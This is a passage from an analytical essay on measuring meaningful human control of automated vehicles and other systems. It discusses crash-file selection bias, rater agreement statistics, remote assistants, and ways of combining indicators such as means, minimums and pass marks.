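Crash investigations start from failures, so they can't show how often control succeeds. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Those encounters ended safely, and nobody reconstructed them second by second. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes just in time to miss the stationary car. Investigators recorded this only because the Ford then hit the car.

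This makes it hard to learn which scores matter. Suppose the driver relied too much on the automation in nine out of ten fatal crashes. If nine out of ten drivers on uneventful trips do so too, overreliance doesn't distinguish the crashes from the other trips. If only one in ten does, it is a serious warning sign. Crash files show how common overreliance is in crashes, but not how common it is on uneventful trips.

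Even a long list of crashes can mislead. Uber's test vehicles had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Anyone who studied that list in early 2018 would probably have worried about other drivers rear-ending Uber's cars. Records of crashes under partial automation may also be incomplete. The NTSB found that Ford's data transmissions omit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that carmakers differ in how many incidents they report and how they learn of them.

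Knowing the outcome also affects how a rater interprets earlier events. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a statement attached to the agency's Tempe findings that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place", which is easier to say afterwards. A month before the crash, a visitor would have seen an operator with an award and a clean record, on a route that Uber's cars had travelled almost 50,000 times. That visitor could also have found the braking delay, the unwatched recordings and the lack of a safety manager. A fair score should rest on those facts and be the same if the pedestrian had stepped out of the way. Researchers could test whether the outcome affects scores by giving some raters the complete file and others a version that ends before the impact.

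After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the earlier speed.

Raters may also be inclined to blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were for a crash. Participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

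This may not be a simple error. Participants may have thought that a driver who agrees to supervise a car is responsible for the result even when the task is hard, as a lifeguard might be. But a rater who reasons this way is scoring whether the driver had a duty, while tracing requires someone who is able to fulfil it. The bias would matter most in crashes that leave the driver too little time to react. Its effect is less clear in the Tempe crash, where an attentive operator would probably have had enough time, but it could still lead a rater to stop tracing responsibility too soon, at the operator, and to be too lenient towards Uber.

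### What a crash file can show about an organisation

Defenders of crash analysis can reply that no experiment provides comparable evidence about companies. The steering experiment with the faulty car had no manufacturer to study, and the interviews with Tesla users covered only drivers. In Tempe, investigators could establish when Uber removed the second operator, what it hoped to gain, how many people it had caught using phones and how the braking delay worked. Such decisions make up half of the tracing problem, and a questionnaire for drivers would not uncover them.

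This reply is convincing for questions about what an organisation knew and did. A single file can prove that nobody reviewed the recordings or that the software did not use an object's earlier positions, and neither fact depends on how typical the crash was. Selection becomes a problem only when a rater generalises, for example by concluding that most test operators watch television or that most developers neglect safety.

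The NTSB has called for requirements to record crash data and automatically notify the authorities, which would make the files on partial automation more complete. To learn about ordinary trips, raters would also need recordings of them. Uber already had these, because the camera that filmed the operator on the night of the crash also recorded other trips. Scoring a random sample of those recordings in February 2018, before the fatal crash, would have shown how many operators were watching the road.

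## Agreement between raters and transfer between settings

Another rater might have scored those recordings, or the Tempe operator, differently. A score used for drivers can also mean something different when applied to people who assist driverless cars from an office.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but it can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests of AI agents, human annotators passed only 16.7% of the agents' responses. Someone who failed every response without reading it would have agreed with the annotators 83.3% of the time, more often than the researchers' panel of AI judges did (81.0%).

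Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of AI coding agents, uses the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each answer, so a rater who marks everything as a fail gets a kappa of 0. The two annotators in *TraceDance* had a kappa of 0.31.

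In the steering experiment with the faulty car, George and colleagues listed 57 factors, such as monotonous driving, that seemed to affect participants' sense of control and responsibility. Two coders then independently judged whether each factor was present in the participants' written comments.

| | Coder 2: present | Coder 2: absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder 1: present | 38 | 9 | 47 |
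| Coder 1: absent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 48 | 9 | 57 |

They agreed on 38 of 57 factors, or 66.7%. If they had marked factors at random but used "present" as often as they did, both would have chosen "present" for 69.4% of factors (47/57 × 48/57) and "absent" for 2.8% (10/57 × 9/57). Chance agreement is therefore 72.2%, which is higher than the observed agreement:

kappa = (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.20

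Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that coders guess on only some items, and that they guess less when one answer dominates. With two possible answers, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "present" answers. Here p is 95/114, or 83.3%, so chance agreement is only 27.8%:

AC1 = (0.667 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278) = 0.54

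The coefficients differ because Cohen treats the frequent use of "present" as a reason to expect agreement by luck, while Gwet treats it as a sign that the coders were rarely guessing. George and colleagues prefer AC1 because the coders never agreed that a factor was absent, which can distort kappa. But the coders probably never agreed on an absence because of how the list was made. One coder had first gone through the comments and noted every topic, so the list was unlikely to include a factor that neither coder could find. Both coefficients assume that such factors could occur. A more informative figure may be that when one coder marked a factor as present, the other did too about 80% of the time.

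The agreement scores also depend on what counts as an item. George and colleagues define an item as a pair of a factor and a response, but report results for 57 factors. With 24 participants, there could be 1,368 pairs. If each of the 57 results in the table concerned one participant, and both coders marked the remaining 1,311 pairs as absent, the coders would still have disagreed 19 times, but kappa would be 0.79 and AC1 0.99.

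The coders then discussed their disagreements and merged overlapping factors, which left 47. Their consensus doesn't show that another pair of coders would have produced the same list. More importantly, all these figures concern the coding of themes in people's comments, so they don't show whether two raters would give the car the same score for tracking or tracing.

### What to expect from raters of control

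Independent raters do not seem to have scored the same system on tracking or tracing in any published study. Suryana and colleagues probably came closest when they judged passages from interviews with Tesla users against criteria for both conditions. They mention no second rater in their description of the method.

Accident analysts have a similar problem with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human causes of accidents into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and organisational influences. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how consistently people apply it. Two analysts might agree that Uber's supervision was at fault in Tempe but choose different categories within supervision. Dividing categories more finely can therefore lower raw agreement but cannot raise it, and the same is true of dividing a scale into more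 points.

Some recent evaluations of AI systems used ordered scales like the one for tracing. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security measures from 0 to 3. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports rater agreement on a five-point scale of how much work people had delegated to an AI. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed skills for AI agents that do medical research.

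| What was scored | Same score | Within one step | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures | 60% | 97% | 0.58 (linear), 0.73 (quadratic) |
| Delegation to an AI | 50% | 100% | 0.65 (quadratic) |
| Medical research skills | 37% | 75% | 0.27 (linear) |

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, a one-step difference counts as a third of the maximum disagreement with linear weights, but only a ninth with quadratic weights. This is why the same security scores gave kappas of both 0.58 and 0.73. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the data, since they could otherwise raise kappa without any rater changing a score. Both kinds of weights also treat the steps as equally large, which may not be true of a six-point scale for tracing.

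The security assessors disagreed mainly when documents described a measure but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Raters of tracing would face the same difficulty with a driver who has a manual in the glove compartment when nothing shows that the driver has read it. Agreeing to count only demonstrated understanding would probably make their scores more consistent, but they shouldn't choose this reading of the tracing condition merely because it is easier to score.

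*MedSkillAudit* attributes the experts' poor agreement partly to the lack of anchors, which are descriptions of what qualifies for each score. The three evaluations differ in too many ways to show how much anchors would help raters score tracing.

### A study of agreement

A suitable study could give six raters with different backgrounds the same 40 case files. The files should describe the kinds of systems for which regulators or companies would use the score, and should include some where one person has the knowledge and another accepts the responsibility. The raters would work alone after practising on other cases. They would need anchors such as these:

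| Score | Understanding | Moral awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wrongly predicts most of the system's failures | Thinks somebody else must answer for them |
| 3 | Knows the main limits but can't apply them to new situations | Accepts responsibility in general but not for known weaknesses |
| 5 | Correctly predicts the system's behaviour in nearly all test situations | Accepts responsibility and has acted on it, for example by restricting the system's use |

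Each rater would first list the relevant people and reasons independently. The researchers would compare these lists, then give every rater the same list to score. If the raters agreed only after receiving the shared list, the main problem would be deciding which people and reasons are relevant, and better anchors wouldn't solve it.

Weighted kappa suits pairs of raters. For all six together, the researchers could use an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters. Like weighted kappa, it treats the steps on the scale as equal. It also depends on the choice of cases, because including some extremely good and bad systems would raise it even if the raters still disagreed about ordinary ones.

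An estimate of agreement based on only two raters would be very uncertain. In *MedSkillAudit*, two experts scored the same 74 skills, and their intraclass correlation was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49. If the true intraclass correlation for tracing were 0.6, the margin of error with 40 cases would be about 0.20 for two raters and 0.13 for six raters, by a standard approximation.

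The researchers should also compare the scores for each aspect, since the final score can hide disagreement. Suppose one rater gives a driver a 2 for understanding and a 5 for moral awareness, while another gives her a 5 and a 2. Both arrive at a tracing score of 2, but only the first rater would send her on a course about the car's limits.

### Whether a score keeps its meaning

Even if raters agree when they score cars, their scores may not be comparable with scores from a hospital. A measure has measurement invariance if people who are alike in what it measures get the same score on average, whatever their group or setting. Bathroom scales that are accurate on tiles but read three kilos too low on carpet lack this property. They can still show who is heavier among people weighed on carpet, but not whether someone weighed on carpet is heavier than someone weighed on tiles.

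For a questionnaire, researchers check whether the same statements belong together in each group, and whether a real increase in what is being measured raises the ratings by the same amount in each. If both hold, they can compare changes between groups. To compare levels, they must also show that people at the same real level give the same rating. For example, a surgeon and a driver may accept equal responsibility, but the surgeon may rate hers two points lower because her profession sets a higher standard.

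Nobody could run these checks on George and colleagues' questionnaire as it stands, because it has only one statement about having sufficient control and one about feeling responsible, with no others on the same subjects to compare them with. Some statements also didn't apply after manual driving, when there was no automation to understand or trust, so participants then rated only control, responsibility and safety.

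Calvert has tried to make the theory independent of any one field. He compares defence, driving and healthcare, and derives nine principles for applying meaningful human control. His diagram puts the technology and its user at the centre, with a remote controller on the boundary between proximal and distal influence. Designers, trainers and the surroundings are further out, followed by regulators and society. To adapt the diagram, a team identifies the field's legal and ethical constraints, decides where a person must be able to intervene, and checks the result with the people involved. For diagnostic software, for example, the team must specify whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible.

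This is a good way to transfer questions between fields, but not scores. Calvert writes that research on measuring meaningful human control is naturally "very domain specific". One of his principles also adds redundancy, such as a backup system, which he says isn't part of the theory but can increase the degree of control. A second braking computer may help a car keep responding to pedestrians when the first one fails, but a good tracking test would already detect this, so scoring redundancy separately would count the benefit twice. The backup also wouldn't give anyone a better understanding of the car.

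### Remote assistants

The relevant person can change even within driving. Remote assistants help driverless cars in ambiguous situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching any car continuously, and the software can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car.

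Other companies divide the work differently. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's assistants cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck is meant to pull over safely if nobody answers. Tesla's assistants can take control and drive at up to 16 km/h, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary by the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey of seven companies' replies to him. A questionnaire for "remote assistants" would therefore cover people with very different powers.

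Measures designed for drivers mostly don't suit remote assistants. An assistant has no reason to know what surrounds a car that hasn't asked for help, so a low score for situation awareness wouldn't be a fault. Waymo's median latency, 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from abroad, also measures only a signal's one-way travel time. Intervention latency would include the time until an assistant is free, understands the scene and answers. Markey asked for the time until a human begins to respond, but the averages his office reports, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, are one-way delays.

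All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. May Mobility replied that the numbers would be misleading without standard definitions. This is a reasonable concern, since a car may rarely ask for help either because it is capable or because it doesn't recognise difficult situations. But the company could have published its definition along with the number.

Markey's office describes an incident that shows why tracking also needs a new list of reasons. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car tracked the assistant's reasons but not the legislator's more distal reason, which was to protect children. The office asks whether a slow connection or the assistant's lack of an American driving licence contributed, but gives no evidence that either did.

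The assistant is also unlikely to satisfy tracing for the whole journey, because she sees only the situations that trigger a request for help. The engineers who set those triggers, or the managers who decide how many assistants to employ, are better candidates. Suryana claims that operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, an assistant who answers occasional calls would rarely feel responsible for a car's whole journey. An engineer, however, can accept responsibility for the car without watching it.

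### Doctors and commanders

The differences are larger outside driving. Calvert notes that surgeons usually control surgical robots directly, with the robot copying their movements, while diagnostic software raises the question of who makes the decision. The most important decisions about an autonomous weapon may come before launch.

| | Driver supervising a car | Remote assistant | Physician using diagnostic software | Commander using an autonomous weapon |
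| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main decision | When to intervene | What to advise | Whether to accept the diagnosis | Whether, where and when to use it |
| "I had sufficient control" | Applies to the car | Applies to the advice | Applies to the treatment decision | Applies mainly before launch |
| Looking at the road | Applies | Applies only during a request | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Intervention latency | Usually seconds | Time to answer a request | Depends on the patient's condition | Intervention may be impossible after launch |
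| Predicting the system's errors | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Others who may satisfy tracing | Engineers | Engineers, managers | Hospital staff, supplier's staff | Programmers, senior officers |

The item on predicting errors transfers best, although its questions would have to change. The person-first rule also transfers, since it doesn't depend on what the system does. But the same test result may deserve different scores in different settings. Correctly predicting 90% of a system's behaviour may be enough for someone supervising slow delivery robots and far too little for a commander. If a traffic engineer gives the robot supervisor a 5 and an officer gives the commander a 2, both scores may be reasonable, but they don't show that the supervisor understands her system better.

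Researchers could find out how much of such a gap comes from the raters by giving people from each field the same short descriptions to score, such as "The person in charge knows the system's main limits, has never seen it fail and expects the supplier to answer for any harm." If physicians score these descriptions one point lower on average than traffic engineers do, a hospital system with a 3 and a car with a 4 may be under equally good control.

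## Combining indicators into one overall degree

Even if raters agreed on every score, a regulator would still have to base one decision on several scores. Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles, and raters score its system from 0 to 5 on four indicators (the scores here are invented). The shuttle responds well to relevant changes in a situation (4) and reliably ignores irrelevant ones (5). The engineer who knows it best understands it well (4) but thinks somebody else must answer for its failures (1), and nobody else at the company scores higher on both of these indicators.

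| Way of combining the scores | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (4 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.5 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of 4 × 5 × 4 × 1 ≈ 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1 |
| Pass mark of 3 on each indicator | Fail |
| Profile with no total | 4, 5, 4, 1 |

Going by the mean, this is a fairly good system. Going by the minimum, it is one of the worst.

### What necessary conditions imply

Economists face the same choice when they rank countries. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the arithmetic mean as fully compensatory, because a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on any other. A country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets the same mean as a country with four 6s.

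A high score for tracking shouldn't make up for a low score for tracing, or the reverse, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that a system has to satisfy both. Better sensors, for example, don't make anyone at the shuttle company accept responsibility. Calvert and Mecacci's formula for the overtaking car has this flaw because it adds the two scores, so a car with no tracing at all can still get a positive total.

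The geometric mean is a compromise. It gives the country with a 21 and three 1s only 2.14, compared with 6 for the other country. It also gives people more reason to work on the weakest indicator. If the shuttle company raises moral awareness from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, whereas raising understanding from 4 to 5 adds only 6%. Either change adds 0.25 to the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, which seems right for necessary conditions. But this depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 5, scores of 4, 5, 4 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0. If the same scale ran from 1 to 6, those scores would be 5, 6, 5 and 1, with a geometric mean of 3.5.

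Taking the minimum, as the evaluation cascade does, fits the theory better because high scores on other indicators cannot make up for the lowest one. One weakness is that it ignores all the other scores, so the shuttle gets the same overall 1 as a system that scores 1 on every indicator. Comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal would separate the two.

The other weakness is that rating errors pull the minimum down. Suppose a system deserves a 4 on every indicator, but each rating is equally likely to come out as 3, 4 or 5. With one indicator, the minimum is 3 a third of the time. With four it is 3 about 80% of the time, and with eight about 96%, so a company would lose points because raters tested its system more thoroughly. To reduce this effect, several raters could score each indicator, and the analyst could use the lowest of the median scores.

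Because tracking and tracing are both necessary, a system that entirely lacks tracing isn't under meaningful human control, however well it tracks. Taking the minimum of the two scores also ranks a system with a 4 and a 4 above one with a 5 and a 3, which doesn't follow from both conditions being necessary.

### Scales that only give an order

If a scale's points only show order, renumbering them can reverse which of two systems has the higher mean. This happened earlier with system X, which scored 5 and 2, and system Y, which scored 3 on both indicators. Renumbering can also give Y the higher geometric mean instead of X, but Y has the higher minimum under either numbering.

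But the minimum is this stable only if both indicators are renumbered in the same way. If a stricter team rewrote the levels of the first indicator so that Y's 3 became a 1 while X's 5 stayed a 5, X would have the higher minimum. Using the minimum, like using the cascade, means assuming that a 2 on one indicator is as bad as a 2 on another.

Counting wins avoids this assumption. The analyst compares two systems on one indicator at a time and prefers the one that does better on more of them. X and Y win one each, so they tie. With three or more systems, the results can go round in a circle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet found in voting in the 18th century. Suppose three cars rank as follows:

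| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to reasons | A | B | C |
| Understanding | C | A | B |
| Moral awareness | B | C | A |

Comparing systems by counting the indicators on which each one scores higher can fail to produce an overall winner. For example, system A could beat B on two indicators, B could beat C on two, and C could beat A on two. Counting wins also ignores how large they are, and a system that beats all the others may still be unfit for the road.

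Pass marks require the fewest assumptions. Because each indicator can have its own pass mark, someone only has to decide how much of each is enough, not whether a 2 for understanding is as bad as a 2 for moral awareness.

Indicators in different units, such as seconds and percentages, need a common scale before anyone can average them. A popular method gives the best system in the comparison a 1, the worst a 0, and the others values in between. If three cars have intervention latencies of 2, 3 and 4 seconds, the middle one gets 0.5. Add a fourth car with a latency of 10 seconds, and the same car gets 0.875, although its latency is still 3 seconds. Fixed reference points, such as the time a driver has to intervene, would prevent this.

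### Who sets the weights

A weighted mean lets some indicators count more than others. These weights are in addition to any that an evaluator has already given to different people's reasons within the tracking score. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and this applies to equal weights too.

A common method is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the indicators, then average the results. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators; with more, people struggle to be consistent. The experts should know the whole field, because a specialist in eye tracking might give too many points to gaze. For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the environment against the economy, ordinary voters are the right experts, according to the handbook. Weighing a car's response to pedestrians against its owner's convenience seems to be a similar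 choice.

Experts may also misunderstand the effect of the weights they assign. In a weighted mean, the weights determine how large a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. If response to reasons has a weight of 0.4 and moral awareness has a weight of 0.1, gaining one point on response makes up for losing four points on moral awareness. An expert who meant only that response is more important may not have agreed to that trade-off.

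Statistical methods don't solve the problem of choosing weights. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of indicators that rise and fall together, can produce weights without asking anyone, but these weights correct for overlap and don't measure importance. If moral awareness varied independently of the other indicators, it might get little weight, even though tracing requires it. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. Politicians then can't complain that the weights are unfair, but the shuttle company could hide its main failing by putting almost all the weight on the other three indicators.

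Equal weights can also count one thing several times. Suppose an index contains the share of time a driver looks at the road, the share of time she holds the wheel, the number of warnings she gets and one test of how the car responds to cyclists. Three of these four indicators concern her attention, so attention gets 75% of the weight. The analyst could first combine these three into one attention score.

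Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. In one index of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD leaves open whether the two measure the same thing, since that also depends on what the index is about. Understanding and moral awareness might correlate just as strongly among drivers, perhaps because careful people read the manual and take responsibility. They would still be separate requirements, and an analyst who dropped one as redundant would miss the engineer at the shuttle company.

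### Testing how much the choices matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how far a result depends on such choices. The handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, applied to 23 countries. Five ways of setting the weights put South Korea between 2nd and 6th. With equal weights but three different rules for combining the indicators, it came 5th by the arithmetic mean, 9th by a method based on counting wins and 16th by the geometric mean. Korea did very well on some indicators but very badly on others, such as internet use, and very low scores reduce a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean. Norway's rank depended more on the weights, ranging from 5th to 16th across the five sets of weights and from 6th to 12th across the three rules.

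A full analysis varies all the choices at once. A computer repeatedly picks weights, a rule for combining the indicators and a way of converting units at random, sometimes leaves out an indicator, and recalculates the ranking. The analyst then reports the range of ranks for each country and works out which choices caused most of the variation.

When only two systems are compared, it may be enough to calculate the weight at which their ranking changes. Suppose the shuttle's rival scores 3 on all four indicators. If the other three indicators share the remaining weight equally, the shuttle has the higher arithmetic mean as long as moral awareness gets less than 40% of the weight. With the geometric mean, a weight of 25% is enough to put the rival ahead. With the minimum, the rival is always ahead, but only because of the engineer's 1 for moral awareness. If that 1 should have been a 4, the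 shuttle's minimum would rise from 1 to 4, while its equally weighted arithmetic mean would rise only from 3.5 to 4.25.

Analysts should exclude unsuitable rules before running this kind of analysis and vary only the choices that remain open, because the analysis can't determine which rule is right. If the shuttle came first in 70% of random combinations, many of those combinations would have used an arithmetic mean, which there is good theoretical reason to reject. The OECD warns that robustness isn't enough without a sound theoretical framework.

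### Causes and results of control

Some indicators are causes of control, such as training. Others are results of it, such as smooth intervention when the automation fails. Averaging them can favour the worse system:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training of operators | 5 | 2 |
| Smooth intervention | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Company A comes out ahead, although B's operators intervene better. Perhaps B's system is easier to understand, so its operators need less training. For a similar reason, the handbook criticises innovation indexes that add research spending to the number of new products. An index of performance should include only the products, or the products per unit of spending.

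Adding a training score to the overall degree counts the benefit of effective training twice, because that benefit already shows up in the operator's interventions. It also gives credit for training that has no effect. In the Tempe crash, a pooled score would have offset some of the operator's inattention with credit for her training.

Indicators that measure causes of understanding also need different statistical checks from those that measure its results. If smooth intervention and correct predictions of the car's behaviour both result from understanding the car, they should tend to rise together, so a low correlation between them would be a reason to doubt at least one. Training and a clearly designed display may both improve understanding without being related, so a low correlation between them is no reason to drop either.

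Training records can be useful, especially where failures are so rare that nobody has seen an operator intervene. But using them requires a model of how training affects understanding, and how understanding, traffic and the car's design affect intervention. If earlier data show that trained operators handle 80% of failures well and untrained ones 60%, a new operator's training record is valuable evidence. Once she has handled 190 of 200 varied failures well, the record adds almost nothing. An average with fixed weights would count her training equally in both cases.

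### One number or a profile

A single number is easier to understand than a long list of indicators, and it makes it easier to compare systems or follow one over time. It may also attract more public attention, which puts pressure on companies to improve. A regulator with 200 systems and enough staff to inspect 20 could reasonably use the number to decide which to inspect first.

A total is much less suitable for approving a system, because it can hide a serious failing and make it harder to see what to fix. If the shuttle company improved its sensors so that response to reasons rose from 4 to 5, the mean would rise to 3.75, but there would still be nobody who understands the shuttle and would answer for it. A total also tempts people to leave out whatever is hard to measure, which here would probably be moral awareness.

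Approval requires a yes or a no, and a profile with minimum levels can provide it without a total. For the shuttle, it might look like this:

| Indicator | Minimum | Three raters' scores | Median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to relevant changes | 4 | 4, 4, 5 | 4 | Pass |
| Ignores irrelevant changes | 3 | 4, 5, 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Engineer's understanding | 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 4 | Pass |
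| Same engineer's moral awareness | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | Fail |

The last two rows concern the same person, in line with the person-first rule. The profile also shows that the evidence for the engineer's understanding is weak. One rater scored it below the minimum, so the regulator might want another test before relying on that pass.

Setting minimum levels requires value judgements, as setting weights does, and two similar systems can be treated very differently if they fall on opposite sides of a minimum. But an authority that approves some vehicles and rejects others is applying a threshold anyway, and companies can challenge it only if they know what it is.

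Publishing the whole profile would give companies a reason to do better than the minimum. If one approved shuttle scores higher than another on at least one indicator and no lower on the rest, a city can prefer it without weighting the indicators. But if one scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the other 4, 4, 4 and 5, the city has to decide whether it cares more about the shuttle's response to reasons or the engineer's acceptance of responsibility.
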